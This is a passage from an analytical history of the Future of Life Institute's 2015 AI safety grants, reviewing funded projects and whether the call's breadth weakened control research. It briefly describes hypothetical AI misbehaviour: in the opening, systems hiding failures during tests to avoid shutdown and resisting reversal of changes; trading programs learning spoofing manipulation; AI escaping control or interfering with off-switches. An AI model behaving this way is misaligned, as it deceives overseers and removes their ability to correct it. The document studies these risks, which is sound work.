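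A more serious difficulty is that a capable system might behave well only during the tests. Systems able to plan may have an incentive to hide failures that would lead to their shutdown, according to the description of a MIRI workshop on robustness that Steunebrink attended in June 2016. If a system did this, its teachers would see only successes. Reversible changes also help little if the system can prevent people from reversing them. Steunebrink's approach therefore still needs some form of the corrigibility that Fallenstein was studying, and Fallenstein's models would eventually need tests on real systems.

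### Changing motives and AI police

Seth Herd of the University of Colorado questioned another assumption, that advanced AI would maximise a goal. Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (2016) notes that most research considered such systems, but mammals' brains work very differently. People start with innate motives such as hunger and learn other goals later. Herd thought engineers might copy this arrangement because neuroscientists already understood it fairly well and it could produce complex behaviour from simple principles.

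He planned to study two ways such a system could change as it learned. In motivational drift, the motives change. A person may first want money to buy food and later want it for its own sake. In representational drift, the motive stays the same but the concepts it relies on change. A system might keep its motive to avoid hurting people after its concept of a "person" had narrowed to exclude some of them. A test for changes in its motives might not reveal this.

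Herd's team planned to observe a neural network model of human decision-making in a very simple environment. The model could not do any useful task, so stable behaviour would be only weak evidence that a more intelligent system would be stable. Unstable behaviour would be more informative, because it would give designers a specific problem to look for. The work's value also depended on whether anyone would build advanced AI modelled on the brain.

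Adrian Weller of Cambridge investigated using some AI agents to police others. The policing agents would report unusual or undesirable behaviour and might set traps to catch misbehaving agents. Weller also planned to study simple models of agents that evolve and adapt, and to look for possible guarantees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*. The grant funded a one-year exploration, likely to be extended if it went well.

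AI police could watch far more activity than human supervisors, but their usefulness depends on how different they are from one another. If three of them each detect 90% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of violations will escape all three. If they share a design and have the same blind spot, they could all miss the same 10%. Agents that learned from similar data would probably share some weaknesses. Weller left open whether the police should be able to act against other agents as well as report them. That power would allow a faster response, but people would then need a way to correct the police.

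## Awards for economics, law, weapons, forecasting, education and a policy centre

The other fifteen awards dealt more with how people would live with, regulate and prepare for AI systems than with how to build them. Some winners studied effects already visible in 2015, such as the behaviour of trading programs in the stock market. Others wanted to estimate when superintelligence might arrive or work out which policies should be in place by then.

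### Taxes and jobs

Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, started from a conflict between incentives and redistribution, which he describes in Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Webb* (2016). Technological progress depends on human effort, and people generally make less effort when the government taxes it more. But automation could leave less skilled workers poor or unemployed, and the money to support them has to come from people who still earn, so progress seems to create a need for taxes that discourage further progress.

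A simple budget shows how quickly the tax rate could rise. Suppose a share *u* of the population has no work and receives a payment *b* each, while everyone else earns *w* and pays tax at a rate *t*. The budget balances when

*t* = (*b*/*w*) × *u*/(1 − *u*).

If the payment is 30% of a worker's earnings, the tax rate is about 3% when a tenth of the population is out of work, 30% when half is, and 70% when seven-tenths are. If a high rate makes people work less, their earnings (*w*) fall and the rate has to rise further. But if automation doubles what the remaining workers earn and the payment stays the same, the 70% rate falls to 35%.

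Webb wanted to find how taxes and subsidies should best change over several decades. A low tax now might speed up the growth that pays for support later, but people who lose their jobs now can't wait decades for help. His first premise would also weaken if machines took over research. A government could then tax the owners of the machines without discouraging many inventors, although it might discourage investment.

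Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, proposed a one-day summit to bring the subject to politicians' attention. It would be held in Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies could easily attend. Technologists, economists, sociologists and scholars in the humanities would discuss where technology was going and what research was needed. Vardi considered most media coverage alarmist and hoped for a better-informed debate.

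Kumar's *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (2016) accepts that technology has always created jobs as well as destroying them, but asks whether it will create enough of them soon enough. It compares Detroit's three largest companies in 1990, which were worth $65 billion and employed 1.2 million people, with Silicon Valley's three largest in 2016, which were worth $1.5 trillion and employed 190,000. That is about $54,000 of market value per employee in Detroit and $7.9 million in Silicon Valley. This comparison is weak evidence about total employment, because a company's products can create jobs elsewhere.

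### Many AIs with different owners

David Parkes's project applied mechanism design, the economics of designing rules for self-interested participants, to AIs with different owners. Tacchetti, Koster, Parkes and colleagues point out in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that people already rely on such rules to agree on prices, set taxes and count votes.

AIs could use an auction, for instance. Suppose three delivery robots with different owners want the same charging point, which is worth $10, $7 and $4 to them. If the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the first robot has a reason to bid less than $10, and if it bids too little, a robot that values the charge less will win. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, each robot does best by bidding what the charge is worth to it. The first robot wins and pays $7. Bidding $8 would not lower the price, and bidding $6 would lose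 it the auction. The second robot could win by bidding $11, but it would pay $10 for something worth $7 to it.

Parkes planned to study AIs that learn through rewards. One of his two test problems was experiment design, in which an AI repeatedly chooses between options whose value it doesn't know. Suppose ten firms' AIs could each test a new delivery route. A test costs $2 and its result is worth $1 to each firm, so the group would benefit, but no AI will spend $2 to gain its owner $1. If the other nine firms each pay the tester 20 cents, all ten end up 80 cents better off. A firm might still refuse to share its results because they reveal something about its customers, so Parkes also included methods for protecting privacy.

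The theory usually assumes that a central manager enforces the rules. Kumar notes that the AIs inside a car or a drone would have to cooperate without one, so Parkes could not simply apply existing results from economics.

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied a market in which programs already competed. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016), algorithms managed more than half of the trading in US shares. In August 2012, new software at Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

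An ordinary software error caused Knight's loss. Wellman was also worried that trading programs would learn to manipulate markets without anyone telling them to. One technique is spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel. Suppose a program owns 10,000 shares priced at $30. It places huge orders to buy more, other traders take this as a sign of demand, and the price rises to $30.10. The program sells its shares for an extra $1,000 and cancels the orders. A program rewarded only for profit could discover this by trial and error.

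Wellman planned to simulate a market of trading programs and use game theory to work out which strategies they would settle on. A manipulation is most dangerous if it remains profitable after other traders adapt to it. The team could then test whether changing the market's rules made the manipulation unprofitable. Wellman would also model the debts between financial firms to find out how a false price in one market could cause panic in others. The simulations would involve some guesswork because firms keep their algorithms secret.

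Wellman saw this as practice for regulating more powerful systems, and hoped to learn lessons for "when the superintelligence comes along". Some lessons might carry over, such as how to find loopholes in a rule before an AI does. But a regulator can suspend trading when a program misbehaves, while the control problem is about systems that might prevent people from stopping them. He was still working on the subject in 2025, when he warned in *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* that newer AI could make manipulation worse and open gaps in regulation.

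### Legal liability and research ethics

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, wanted to know who should be responsible when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm. In his abstract in Kumar's *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (2016), he explains that this is difficult because the people who make or use the system may be unable to predict its behaviour, and the system itself is not a legal agent that a court can hold responsible.

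Asaro distinguished causal, legal and moral agency. Suppose someone tells a shopping program to find the cheapest supplier of a medicine, and it buys from an illegal seller. The program is a causal agent because it made the purchase. But it isn't a legal agent, because it can't own money or appear in court, or a moral agent, because it doesn't understand that it did anything wrong. Its owner asked only for a low price, and its developer had never heard of the seller. Neither intended to break the law, and it may be hard to show that either was careless.

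One solution is strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for any harm its product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Volvo intended to accept strict liability for self-driving cars. Suppose a $100 sensor would prevent one accident for every 10,000 cars, and each accident costs $2 million. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents would save an average of $200 per car in accident costs by fitting the sensor. If it could avoid paying by arguing that nobody had foreseen such accidents, it would have less reason to fit the sensor.

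This incentive is weaker for the largest risks. A company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, whether its AI does $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Asaro described his subject as systems that would "supersede current capabilities", a phrase from FLI's priority clause, but the examples in his summary were self-driving cars and shopping assistants. Liability rules suit those much better than they suit an AI system that might escape human control, because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

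Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, proposed to lay the foundations for a code of ethics for AI researchers. The University of Oxford lists the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington as the other members of his team. The team planned to learn from medicine, where researchers routinely consider ethical questions when they design a study, and to apply the lessons to medical AI, self-driving cars and automated trading. They would also explore whether a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence.

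In Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (2016), Boddington later pointed out a difficulty with this comparison. Professional codes assume that people have adequate control over what they produce. An engineer can't excuse a building's collapse by saying it was a surprise, because engineers are supposed to calculate whether a building will stand. Someone who trains a system that nobody fully understands may have a better excuse. Boddington thought such researchers should at least be open about what they don't know. A code for AI would also be harder to enforce than one for doctors, who can lose their licences, since nobody needs a licence to do AI research.

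Wendell Wallach of Yale thought that researchers in different fields were working on parts of the same problem without knowing about one another. They could miss gaps in their own work or repeat what others had done. For example, a lawyer looking for evidence of why a robot had injured someone might benefit from Manuela Veloso's work on robots that explain their actions. In a summary partly reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (2016), Wallach proposed three workshops at the Hastings Center to outline a comprehensive plan for safe autonomous systems. The participants would publish their conclusions in a special report and present them at two public symposia.

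The Future of Life Institute reports that 25 people attended the first workshop in April 2016. Two of its four chairs, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, were leading AI researchers. Meetings like this can prevent duplicated work, but it is hard to show that the participants would not have met anyway.

### Meaningful human control of weapons

Heather Roff's project was about weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. In discussions at the United Nations, governments and campaigners had begun to argue that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by Article 36, a London organisation that worked with Roff. People with different views could agree on the phrase partly because nobody had defined it precisely, and Roff proposed to define it, as Kumar's *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016) explains.

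Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016. They began with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Roff and Moyes then described what human control requires:

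- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and it remains possible to intervene in time.
- Identifiable people are accountable for what happens.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley during the next six hours. There are no civilians in the valley at launch, but four hours later refugees arrive, and the drone finds a tank among them. The drone works as designed, but the commander decided to launch it using information that is now out of date. Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack, and Human Rights Watch (2016) used the same standard to define the weapons it wanted governments to ban.

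Roff justified this standard by a commander's moral and legal duty to take precautions in each attack and to make sure the expected harm is proportionate. In her words, "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent." She also disliked the common assurance that a human would always be "in the loop". People will always decide at some point to use a weapon, so the phrase does not show how much control they have afterwards.

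The project included a public database of existing weapons, because little information was available about how autonomous they already were. By September 2016, Roff had recorded about 20 features of 284 weapons systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries. Most "smart" weapons could move and identify targets by themselves, but few if any could set their own goals.

FLI used the phrase "meaningful human control" twice in its call, once for control of AI systems in general and once in a question about the law. Paul Christiano also used it in his proposal on human oversight. The two subjects overlap because an operator who approves an AI's design for a chemical plant without understanding it has as little real control as a person who presses "fire" on a computer's advice.

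However, a weapon can lack meaningful human control without posing the control problem. A missile that attacks anything with a certain radar signature has no plans of its own and cannot resist being switched off, but a commander may be unable to choose which ship it hits. Roff and Moyes treat technology as a tool that turns a user's intentions into results. A very capable AI system may stop acting as a tool, and it could then interfere with the information and off-switches their framework relies on.

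Later in July, FLI published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI had already announced Roff's award, and its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists the letter as a separate development. Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh worked on the letter with FLI and presented it at a large AI conference. According to FLI, the letter had over 22,000 signatures by the end of the year, including more than 3,000 from AI and robotics researchers.

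The letter's signatories called for a particular policy, while Roff's grant paid for research on a concept that both supporters and opponents of a ban could use. But the research was useful to campaigners, since a ban has to define what it prohibits, and Article 36 had taken a position before the project began. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that where the definition should draw the line was a political decision.

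### Forecasting and strategy

Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, looked for inexpensive ways to learn when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. In one method, Grace compared computers with the brain using "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and a signal crosses each of them once a second, it scores 10¹⁴ TEPS. Computers a thousandth as fast would need about ten doublings in speed to catch up, which would take 20 years at one doubling every two years. This only estimates when the hardware would be fast enough, and people would still need to write the software.

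Grace also collected cases of sudden progress in other technologies to judge whether AI might improve suddenly too, which would leave people less time to prepare. But estimating how common such jumps are also requires knowing how many technologies improved steadily.

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted to map the ways in which people might build superintelligence, as Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (2016) describes. He planned to use fault trees, which engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things:

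1. Somebody builds superintelligence (50% likely).
2. It lacks working safety measures. Its developers may leave them out (20%), or they may include measures that fail (25% of the remaining cases), so the total is 40%.
3. Attempts to contain it fail (50%).

The chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Baum also planned to use influence diagrams, which add people's decisions to the model. If a law halved the chance that developers left out safety measures, the risk would fall from 10% to about 8.1%.

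These figures are invented, and real ones would be largely guesswork. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, but developers who leave out safety measures may be careless about containment as well. If their containment fails 90% of the time, the original risk is 14% and the law reduces it to about 10.1%, which makes the law twice as valuable. A fault tree can therefore help identify which assumptions matter most, even if nobody trusts its final figure.

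Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked which safety work to fund first. His model would take into account when human-level AI might arrive, what kind of system it might be and how much other people would do in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives in ten years, by which time the world will have spent $50 million on safety, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 40 years, after $1 billion of spending. If each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

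probability ÷ total spending.

This gives 0.2/50 = 0.004 for the early case and 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 for the late one. Although the early case is less likely, a dollar spent on it is worth five times as much because fewer people will have time to work on it. People also tend to be better at solving problems close at hand, which Cotton-Barratt called "near-sightedness", and this would increase the difference.

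Training researchers can be an exception. If a dollar spent on it now leads to ten dollars of research later, its value for the late case is 0.008, twice that of direct work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt planned to estimate the real figures from existing forecasts, past attempts to prepare for problems and experts' opinions. FLI had faced the same choice when it divided its money, but his results could only help with later rounds.

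Bart Selman's complexity analysis might show that progress beyond the human level would be fast for some kinds of thinking and slow for others, in which case "superhuman AI" would not arrive all at once. His abstract overstated the agreement among AI researchers when it asserted a "general consensus" that human-level AI was one or two decades away. FLI's research priorities document described wide disagreement, and Grace's project existed partly because so little was known about the timing. The complexity analysis does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

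### Training future researchers

Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality proposed a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. She argued that even very intelligent people have biases that distort their judgement about AI, and that leading alignment researchers had found it crucial to practise overcoming them. The workshop would teach students to overcome these biases, and the organisers would keep in touch to encourage them to work on alignment together.

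The cost was about $2,500 per student, which is low if even a few of them went on to do useful research. But the case for the training relied on the experience of people who already worked on alignment, and the abstract didn't include a way to compare participants with similar students who hadn't attended. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether the workshop changed anyone's career or attracted people who were already interested.

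Jacob Steinhardt's summer programme was for exceptionally gifted high-school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would study AI and related technical subjects, how to avoid common reasoning errors, and how to choose a career that does a lot of good. Two classes would deal specifically with AI's effects on society. Kumar lists two classes by Webb at the programme, one on automation and one on long-term thinking about AI.

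This programme's benefits would take much longer to appear than those of Salamon's workshop. A 17-year-old who attended in 2016 would probably not finish a doctorate until about 2026. FLI had suggested summer schools for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who could start working on AI safety sooner. Younger students are freer to choose a field but also have more time to change their minds. Besides teaching, both programmes encouraged participants to consider a career in AI safety.

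### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

Nick Bostrom proposed a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge to develop policies for governments and industry on the long-term effects of AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015) quotes him on two sources of danger: "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments, and the unprecedented capability of the technology itself. Policies for earlier technologies such as nuclear fission had often come after people started using them. Bostrom argued that this would be too late for superintelligence, because safety strategies might take decades to put into practice.

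The centre would therefore "formulate, analyze, and test" policies before the technology existed. Testing is the hardest of these, since nobody can observe how developers respond to a rule about machines they cannot yet build. Researchers can study similar rules for other technologies or look for loopholes in a proposed one, but a policy designed too early may be based on a mistaken idea of advanced AI.

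FLI's call had no separate policy category for project grants, so a centre was the main way to fund policy work. A centre could also bring together the specialists that policy questions require. If a government wanted to license all large AI projects, for example, engineers would have to judge whether inspectors could detect a secret project, lawyers whether courts could enforce the rule, and economists whether developers would move abroad.

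FLI's press release announced a centre "for studying AI-relevant policy", but the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), published the same day, announced a grant for "policy and technical research". Bostrom expected the money to help create the world's largest group of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts working on the subject. His institute was recruiting specialists in both machine learning and policy.

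The centre's early workshops covered both policy and technical research. "The Control Problem in AI" dealt with value alignment and many technical questions about control, along with geopolitics and government involvement. Another workshop was about responsible AI development, including international governance and surveillance. Combining the two kinds of work made sense because a government can only require safety measures that someone knows how to build. FLI's list of awards has a single figure for the whole centre, not separate ones for policy and technical research.

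## Did the breadth weaken work on the control problem?

Most of the money in the 2015 round did not go to projects on value learning or control. By the Future of Life Institute's list, nine projects squarely on those subjects received $1,271,739, or 19% of the total. A reader who thinks the control problem matters most might conclude that the wide scope of the call diluted work on it. That could mean any of three losses:

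- less money for control, because FLI also paid for research on other topics
- less attention to control from reviewers and applicants
- a looser meaning of "AI safety", so that the name covers almost any worthwhile research on AI

It is hard to find anyone who clearly made these charges. On money, the unsuccessful team that regretted the lack of grants for containing AI systems came closest, but it also thought some of the winners were promising. Some alignment researchers argue more generally that people with other aims rarely make progress on the hardest parts of the problem. On attention, some applicants worried about who sat on the review panel, but Open Philanthropy did not record whether they wanted more specialists in the control problem. On meaning, the clearest critic is Open Philanthropy, which later worried about researchers who described their usual work as safety research.

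### The argument about money

The charge about money depends on four premises:

1. Control was the most important problem in the call.
2. The money was fixed, so other topics displaced control.
3. FLI turned away good control proposals.
4. Near-term and social projects would not help with control.

The first premise has a good argument behind it, since losing control of a superhuman system could be catastrophic and irreversible. FLI also gave priority to research that would still matter for much more capable AI. But the importance of a problem does not determine what another dollar would achieve. Suppose solving problem A is worth ten times as much as solving problem B, but a grant has a 1% chance of solving A and a 20% chance of solving B. The grant for B has twice the expected value. FLI ranked proposals by impact per dollar, so an economist could win a grant even if no one on the panel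 thought unemployment was a greater danger than superintelligence.

### Moving the money

The second premise can be tested by moving money from other topics to the nine projects on value learning and control.

| Source of the money | Amount | Increase for value learning and control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | $136,918 | 11% |
| Economics, law and weapons together | $1,104,210 | 87% |
| Policy centre | $1,500,000 | 118% |
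| Robustness, verification and explanation | $1,660,144 | 131% |

Economics, law and weapons received 16% of the total. Moving all of that money to value learning and control would have nearly doubled their share, from 19% to 35%. If the three machine ethics projects also count as work on control, the starting amount is $1,946,739 and the move would have increased it by 57%. Weapons made little difference under either count because they received only 2% of the total.

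The two largest sources in the table, the policy centre and the robustness projects, are harder to use as evidence against breadth. The policy centre was about the long-term effects of AI, and one of its first workshops was on the control problem. The centre, the four forecasting projects and the nine projects on value learning and control together received about $3.07 million, or 46% of the total, for work mainly about advanced AI. The robustness projects were computer science, so a call restricted to technical research would still have funded them. A call that excluded social topics would therefore have been very different from one that excluded near-term topics.

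The 87% also refers only to this round. GiveWell had estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. Over three years that comes to $6 million, so moving the $1.10 million would have increased the combined spending of the two organisations and the nine projects by about 15%. Without the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied many other risks, the increase would have been about 26%. Either increase would have been welcome in such a small field but would not have transformed it.

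The budget wasn't completely fixed either, because Open Philanthropy sized its grant to cover the proposals the panel considered strongest. If the panel had placed one more control proposal in that group, Open Philanthropy might have funded it without taking money from an economist. Some of Musk's money was also hard to redirect to control research, since CSER had announced in January that a share would go to other disciplines.

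### The missing proposals

Extra money for control would have achieved little unless FLI had rejected control proposals worth funding. Outsiders cannot check this third premise, because the rejected proposals are confidential. FLI did not even publish how many applicants proposed work on control. The nine successful projects are consistent with very different treatment of the subject:

| Control proposals among 300 | Success rate for control | Success rate for other topics |
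|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 10% |
| 75 | 12% | 12% |
| 150 | 6% | 19% |

In the first case the panel funded control proposals three times as often as others, and in the last case only a third as often. Even the true numbers would not be enough to tell whether the panel undervalued control, because a low success rate could also mean that many of the control proposals were poor.

A better test would compare the best rejected control proposals with the weakest funded proposals on other topics. If an independent reader consistently preferred the rejected ones, breadth did weaken work on the control problem. That reader would need the full proposals, their budgets and the panel's written reports. Scores alone would not be enough, because reviewers often disagree about proposals near the cut-off.

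Open Philanthropy had access to this material and was pleased with the panel's decisions. Because it was concerned about advanced AI, it had good reason to notice if strong control proposals were losing to weaker ones on other topics. Its approval is the best available evidence against the third premise, although it had taken part in the decisions it was praising. The proposals that Dario Amodei backed without success might also be informative, but nobody has published their subjects.

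### How much other research helps with control

The fourth premise treats a dollar spent on another topic as a complete loss for control. To test this, let a dollar spent on the funded control projects count as 1. Let *q* be the value for control of a dollar spent on the best rejected control proposals, and *d* the value for control of a dollar spent on the projects they would replace. Moving an amount *M* then increases the value of the round for control by

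*M* × (*q* − *d*).

The increase of 87% assumes that *q* is 1 and *d* is 0, meaning that the rejected proposals were as good as the winners and that economics, law and weapons contributed nothing to control. If *q* were 0.5 and *d* were 0.1, the same transfer would be worth about $442,000, an increase of 35%. For the robustness projects, with *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, moving the whole $1.66 million would be worth only $166,000. With the same *d* and a *q* of 0.3, the transfer would make the round worse for control.

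Nobody has measured *q* or *d*, but there is some evidence about *d*. Open Philanthropy listed transparency, metareasoning, robustness to changes of context, calibration of uncertainty and general forecasting as particularly promising directions, though with low confidence. Manuela Veloso's robots that explain their actions, Percy Liang's work on changed conditions and Brian Ziebart's work on overconfidence all fit this list. A funder mainly concerned with advanced AI therefore saw value in much of the near-term technical research.

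The alignment researchers who value focused work can reasonably reply that making a classifier less confident about unfamiliar pictures does not address a system that understands its situation and hides its mistakes. If such systems are the main danger, *d* could be close to zero even for good research on reliability. It is probably lowest for projects such as Peter Asaro's on liability and Michael Webb's on taxes. But those projects were mainly meant to produce other benefits, which the formula ignores. Moving their money to work on control would have made sense only if the gain for control were worth more than those benefits.

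### Attention and the size of grants

Reviewers probably spent only a modest amount of their time on proposals about economics, law and weapons. Eight awards went to these areas. If finalists in them won about as often as other finalists, there were about 16 of them. At 15 pages each, their proposals would have filled about 240 of roughly 1,100 pages. The panel also included experts in law and economics, who could read many of these proposals while the AI experts concentrated on others.

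A greater risk was that applicants would choose easier subjects. A computer scientist who might have tried to design a corrigible system could submit a project on image recognition instead, since both were eligible. FLI's priority for long-term research gave applicants a reason to choose the harder subject, but FLI did not say how much weight it would give that priority. Measuring the effect would require knowing what the applicants would have proposed under a narrower call, and which of them would not have applied.

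According to Open Philanthropy, some applicants worried instead that FLI had lowered the average grant to fund more projects. Spreading money over more projects, rather than more subjects, affected control research directly. The median award among the nine control projects was $98,400, compared with about $130,000 for all project grants. Five of the nine received less than $100,000. Doubling all five would have cost $255,150, almost exactly what Liang's project received. FLI could therefore have funded much more of control researchers' time without abandoning any other subject, although some of these projects were deliberately small. Adrian Weller, for example, had proposed a one-year exploration.

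### The case for breadth

Open Philanthropy thought it would be "premature to have confident expectations" about which research directions would matter once AI became dangerous. It hoped the round would support experts from different backgrounds and widen the range of approaches, and it was excited by the variety of the proposals.

A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose there are two approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of being workable. If an approach is workable, each project on it has a 50% chance of finding the solution. Two projects on the same approach have a 15% chance of success (0.2 × 0.75), while one project on each has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²). If the first approach instead has a 60% chance of being workable and the second only 10%, putting both projects on the first gives a 45% chance of success, and splitting them gives about 34%. Spreading the money is better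 when the funder has little idea which approach will work, and Open Philanthropy described itself as being in that position.

But this argument only supports trying different approaches to the same problem. It justifies funding both Benja Fallenstein's mathematical theory and Bas Steunebrink's method of teaching and testing, which relied on opposite views about proofs. A labour economics grant cannot be defended as a hedge in the same way, because its success would not help solve the control problem. The economics awards need a separate justification, such as the importance of jobs themselves or the value of bringing more people into the field.

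The second defence was central to Open Philanthropy's interest in the round. It regarded these as the first grants that explicitly sought mainstream academic research on AI safety. The winners included some of the most senior people in AI. Thomas Dietterich was president of the AAAI, Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the field's main meetings. The three received $675,000, or 10% of the money, and none of their projects was among the nine on value learning and control. Rossi told the Future of Life Institute that the programme filled a gap in international funding because of its emphasis on safe AI and "multidisciplinarity". That is a specific reason in favour of breadth, although grant winners can be expected to praise their funder.

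The projects also brought academics and MIRI researchers together. In June 2016 Dietterich, Liang, Weller, Jacob Steinhardt and two MIRI researchers organised the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at a leading machine learning conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists topics including attacks on classifiers and ways to guarantee that a learned policy meets a specification. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field. MIRI researchers could have met academics without FLI's money, but a round limited to MIRI's questions would have given Dietterich and Liang less reason to take part.

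The grants may also have influenced larger funders. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell had persuaded, or at least urged, the National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. An official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so the grants may have played no part. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the publicity around the round and a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but it had no specific evidence. If there was a link, FLI's small grants to mainstream researchers may have helped direct much larger sums, though more for work on reliability and explanation than on control.

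### Open Philanthropy's verdicts

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy gave brief opinions on several groups of grants:

| Group | Grants | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Best for building the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them directly, and they were unlikely to happen without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Would probably not have funded them directly, and some might have happened anyway |
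| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, and fewer if they overlap, so at least eight received no verdict in this list. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in its judgements. It also did not name most of the projects, so it is unclear how many of the 13 in the first two groups were on control.

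Open Philanthropy's verdict on policy is the strongest point here against breadth. If the six projects included the Oxford-Cambridge centre, they received more than a fifth of the money. But a funder may decline a project because it doubts the team or the plan, or expects someone else to pay, without thinking the subject unimportant. Open Philanthropy did not say which of these applied.

The opinion on the eight grants within effective altruism is a reason to think the breadth did less to weaken work on control. MIRI's control project is very likely one of the eight. If MIRI would have done similar work with other donors' money, FLI's $250,000 partly freed that money for something else. MIRI might have spent it on more control research, so the grant could still have helped. But a grant to Dietterich could have produced more additional research than the same amount given to an organisation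 already committed to the subject. Moving money to control in 2015 would often have meant giving it to people who were already working on the problem.

### Old research under a new name

By then Open Philanthropy had also grown somewhat warier of researchers who relabeled their existing work "rather than attempting to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". Open Philanthropy included reliability in that phrase, so it was not objecting to near-term research as such.

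A broad call makes it easier for applicants to relabel existing research because more of it already fits. For example, a laboratory that builds software to recognise pedestrians might need only a new introduction about accidents to enter a call for robust AI, but it would have to find a new problem to enter a call about shutdown. The broad call could therefore attract more applicants and produce less new research per applicant.

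FLI had ruled out "fishing for money" in this way, and its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that it would not renew a grant it had awarded to such a project by mistake. With annual reviews, FLI could limit its loss to about a third of a three-year grant if it caught the problem after the first year. But researchers wrote their own progress reports, and a laboratory that published good papers on pedestrians could report excellent progress. To detect relabelling, a reviewer would have to check how the project differed from the laboratory's earlier plans.

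Relabelling can also loosen the meaning of "AI safety", and FLI's publicity contributed to this. Its call used the phrase "robust and beneficial", but its July press release was titled *$11M AI safety research program launched*, although the winners included projects on unemployment and weapons. Anyone who took the awards of about $7 million as spending on control would have overestimated that spending more than fivefold. A donor could easily conclude from such a headline that the control problem now had plenty of money. FLI published every award and amount, so a careful donor could correct the mistake, but only by classifying the projects.

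### The scarcity of deep learning

The awards were broad but could still miss important areas. Open Philanthropy suspected that withdrawals between rounds had contributed to a shortage of deep learning projects. Of 34 project descriptions on the Future of Life Institute's site, only Fuxin Li's and Kaj Sotala's mention deep learning by name. Their two awards totaled $141,642, or 2.1% of the money, almost the same share as work on autonomous weapons received.

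This count understates the relevant research. Benjamin Rubinstein's method for finding attacks on learning systems could be used on deep networks, and so could Liang's work on training systems for changed conditions. Paul Christiano's question of how people can oversee work they don't understand applies to any very capable system. But a general method can fail on a particular kind of system, and researchers learn about such failures by working with that kind of system.

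How much the gap mattered depended on what advanced AI would be like. Owen Cotton-Barratt did not expect superintelligent systems to use "the same architectures we use today", and if he was right, detailed study of 2015 networks could soon have become useless. But deep learning has remained central. One project in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* studies the optimisers that train modern AI models and will test a change to the transformer, the type of deep network used in today's language models. FLI could not have known this in 2015, but it did know that deep learning was advancing quickly, and the field's leading researchers had signed its open letter.

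With hindsight, the shortage of deep learning research was probably a greater weakness than the funding of work on weapons, law or economics. Limiting the call to the control problem would hardly have helped. Of the nine projects on value learning and control, only Sotala's mentioned deep learning, and its $20,000 grant was 1.6% of the nine projects' funding. If FLI had moved the whole $1.10 million from economics, law and weapons to control and divided it in the same proportions, deep learning would have gained about $17,000. Larger grants and a shorter application might have helped more by keeping some of the teams that withdrew.

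### A narrower round in 2018

FLI's second competition, which opened in December 2017, was for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people on all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. In 2015 FLI had given priority to proposals with long-term relevance, but it now required applicants to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe and beneficial.

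The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explains the change. The field had grown since 2015, but many of the new research groups and funders focused on fairly short-term issues, and AGI still received few resources. FLI did not say that its first round had been too broad. Its reason is consistent with breadth having been right in 2015, when near-term safety also had few funders, and having become less useful by 2018.

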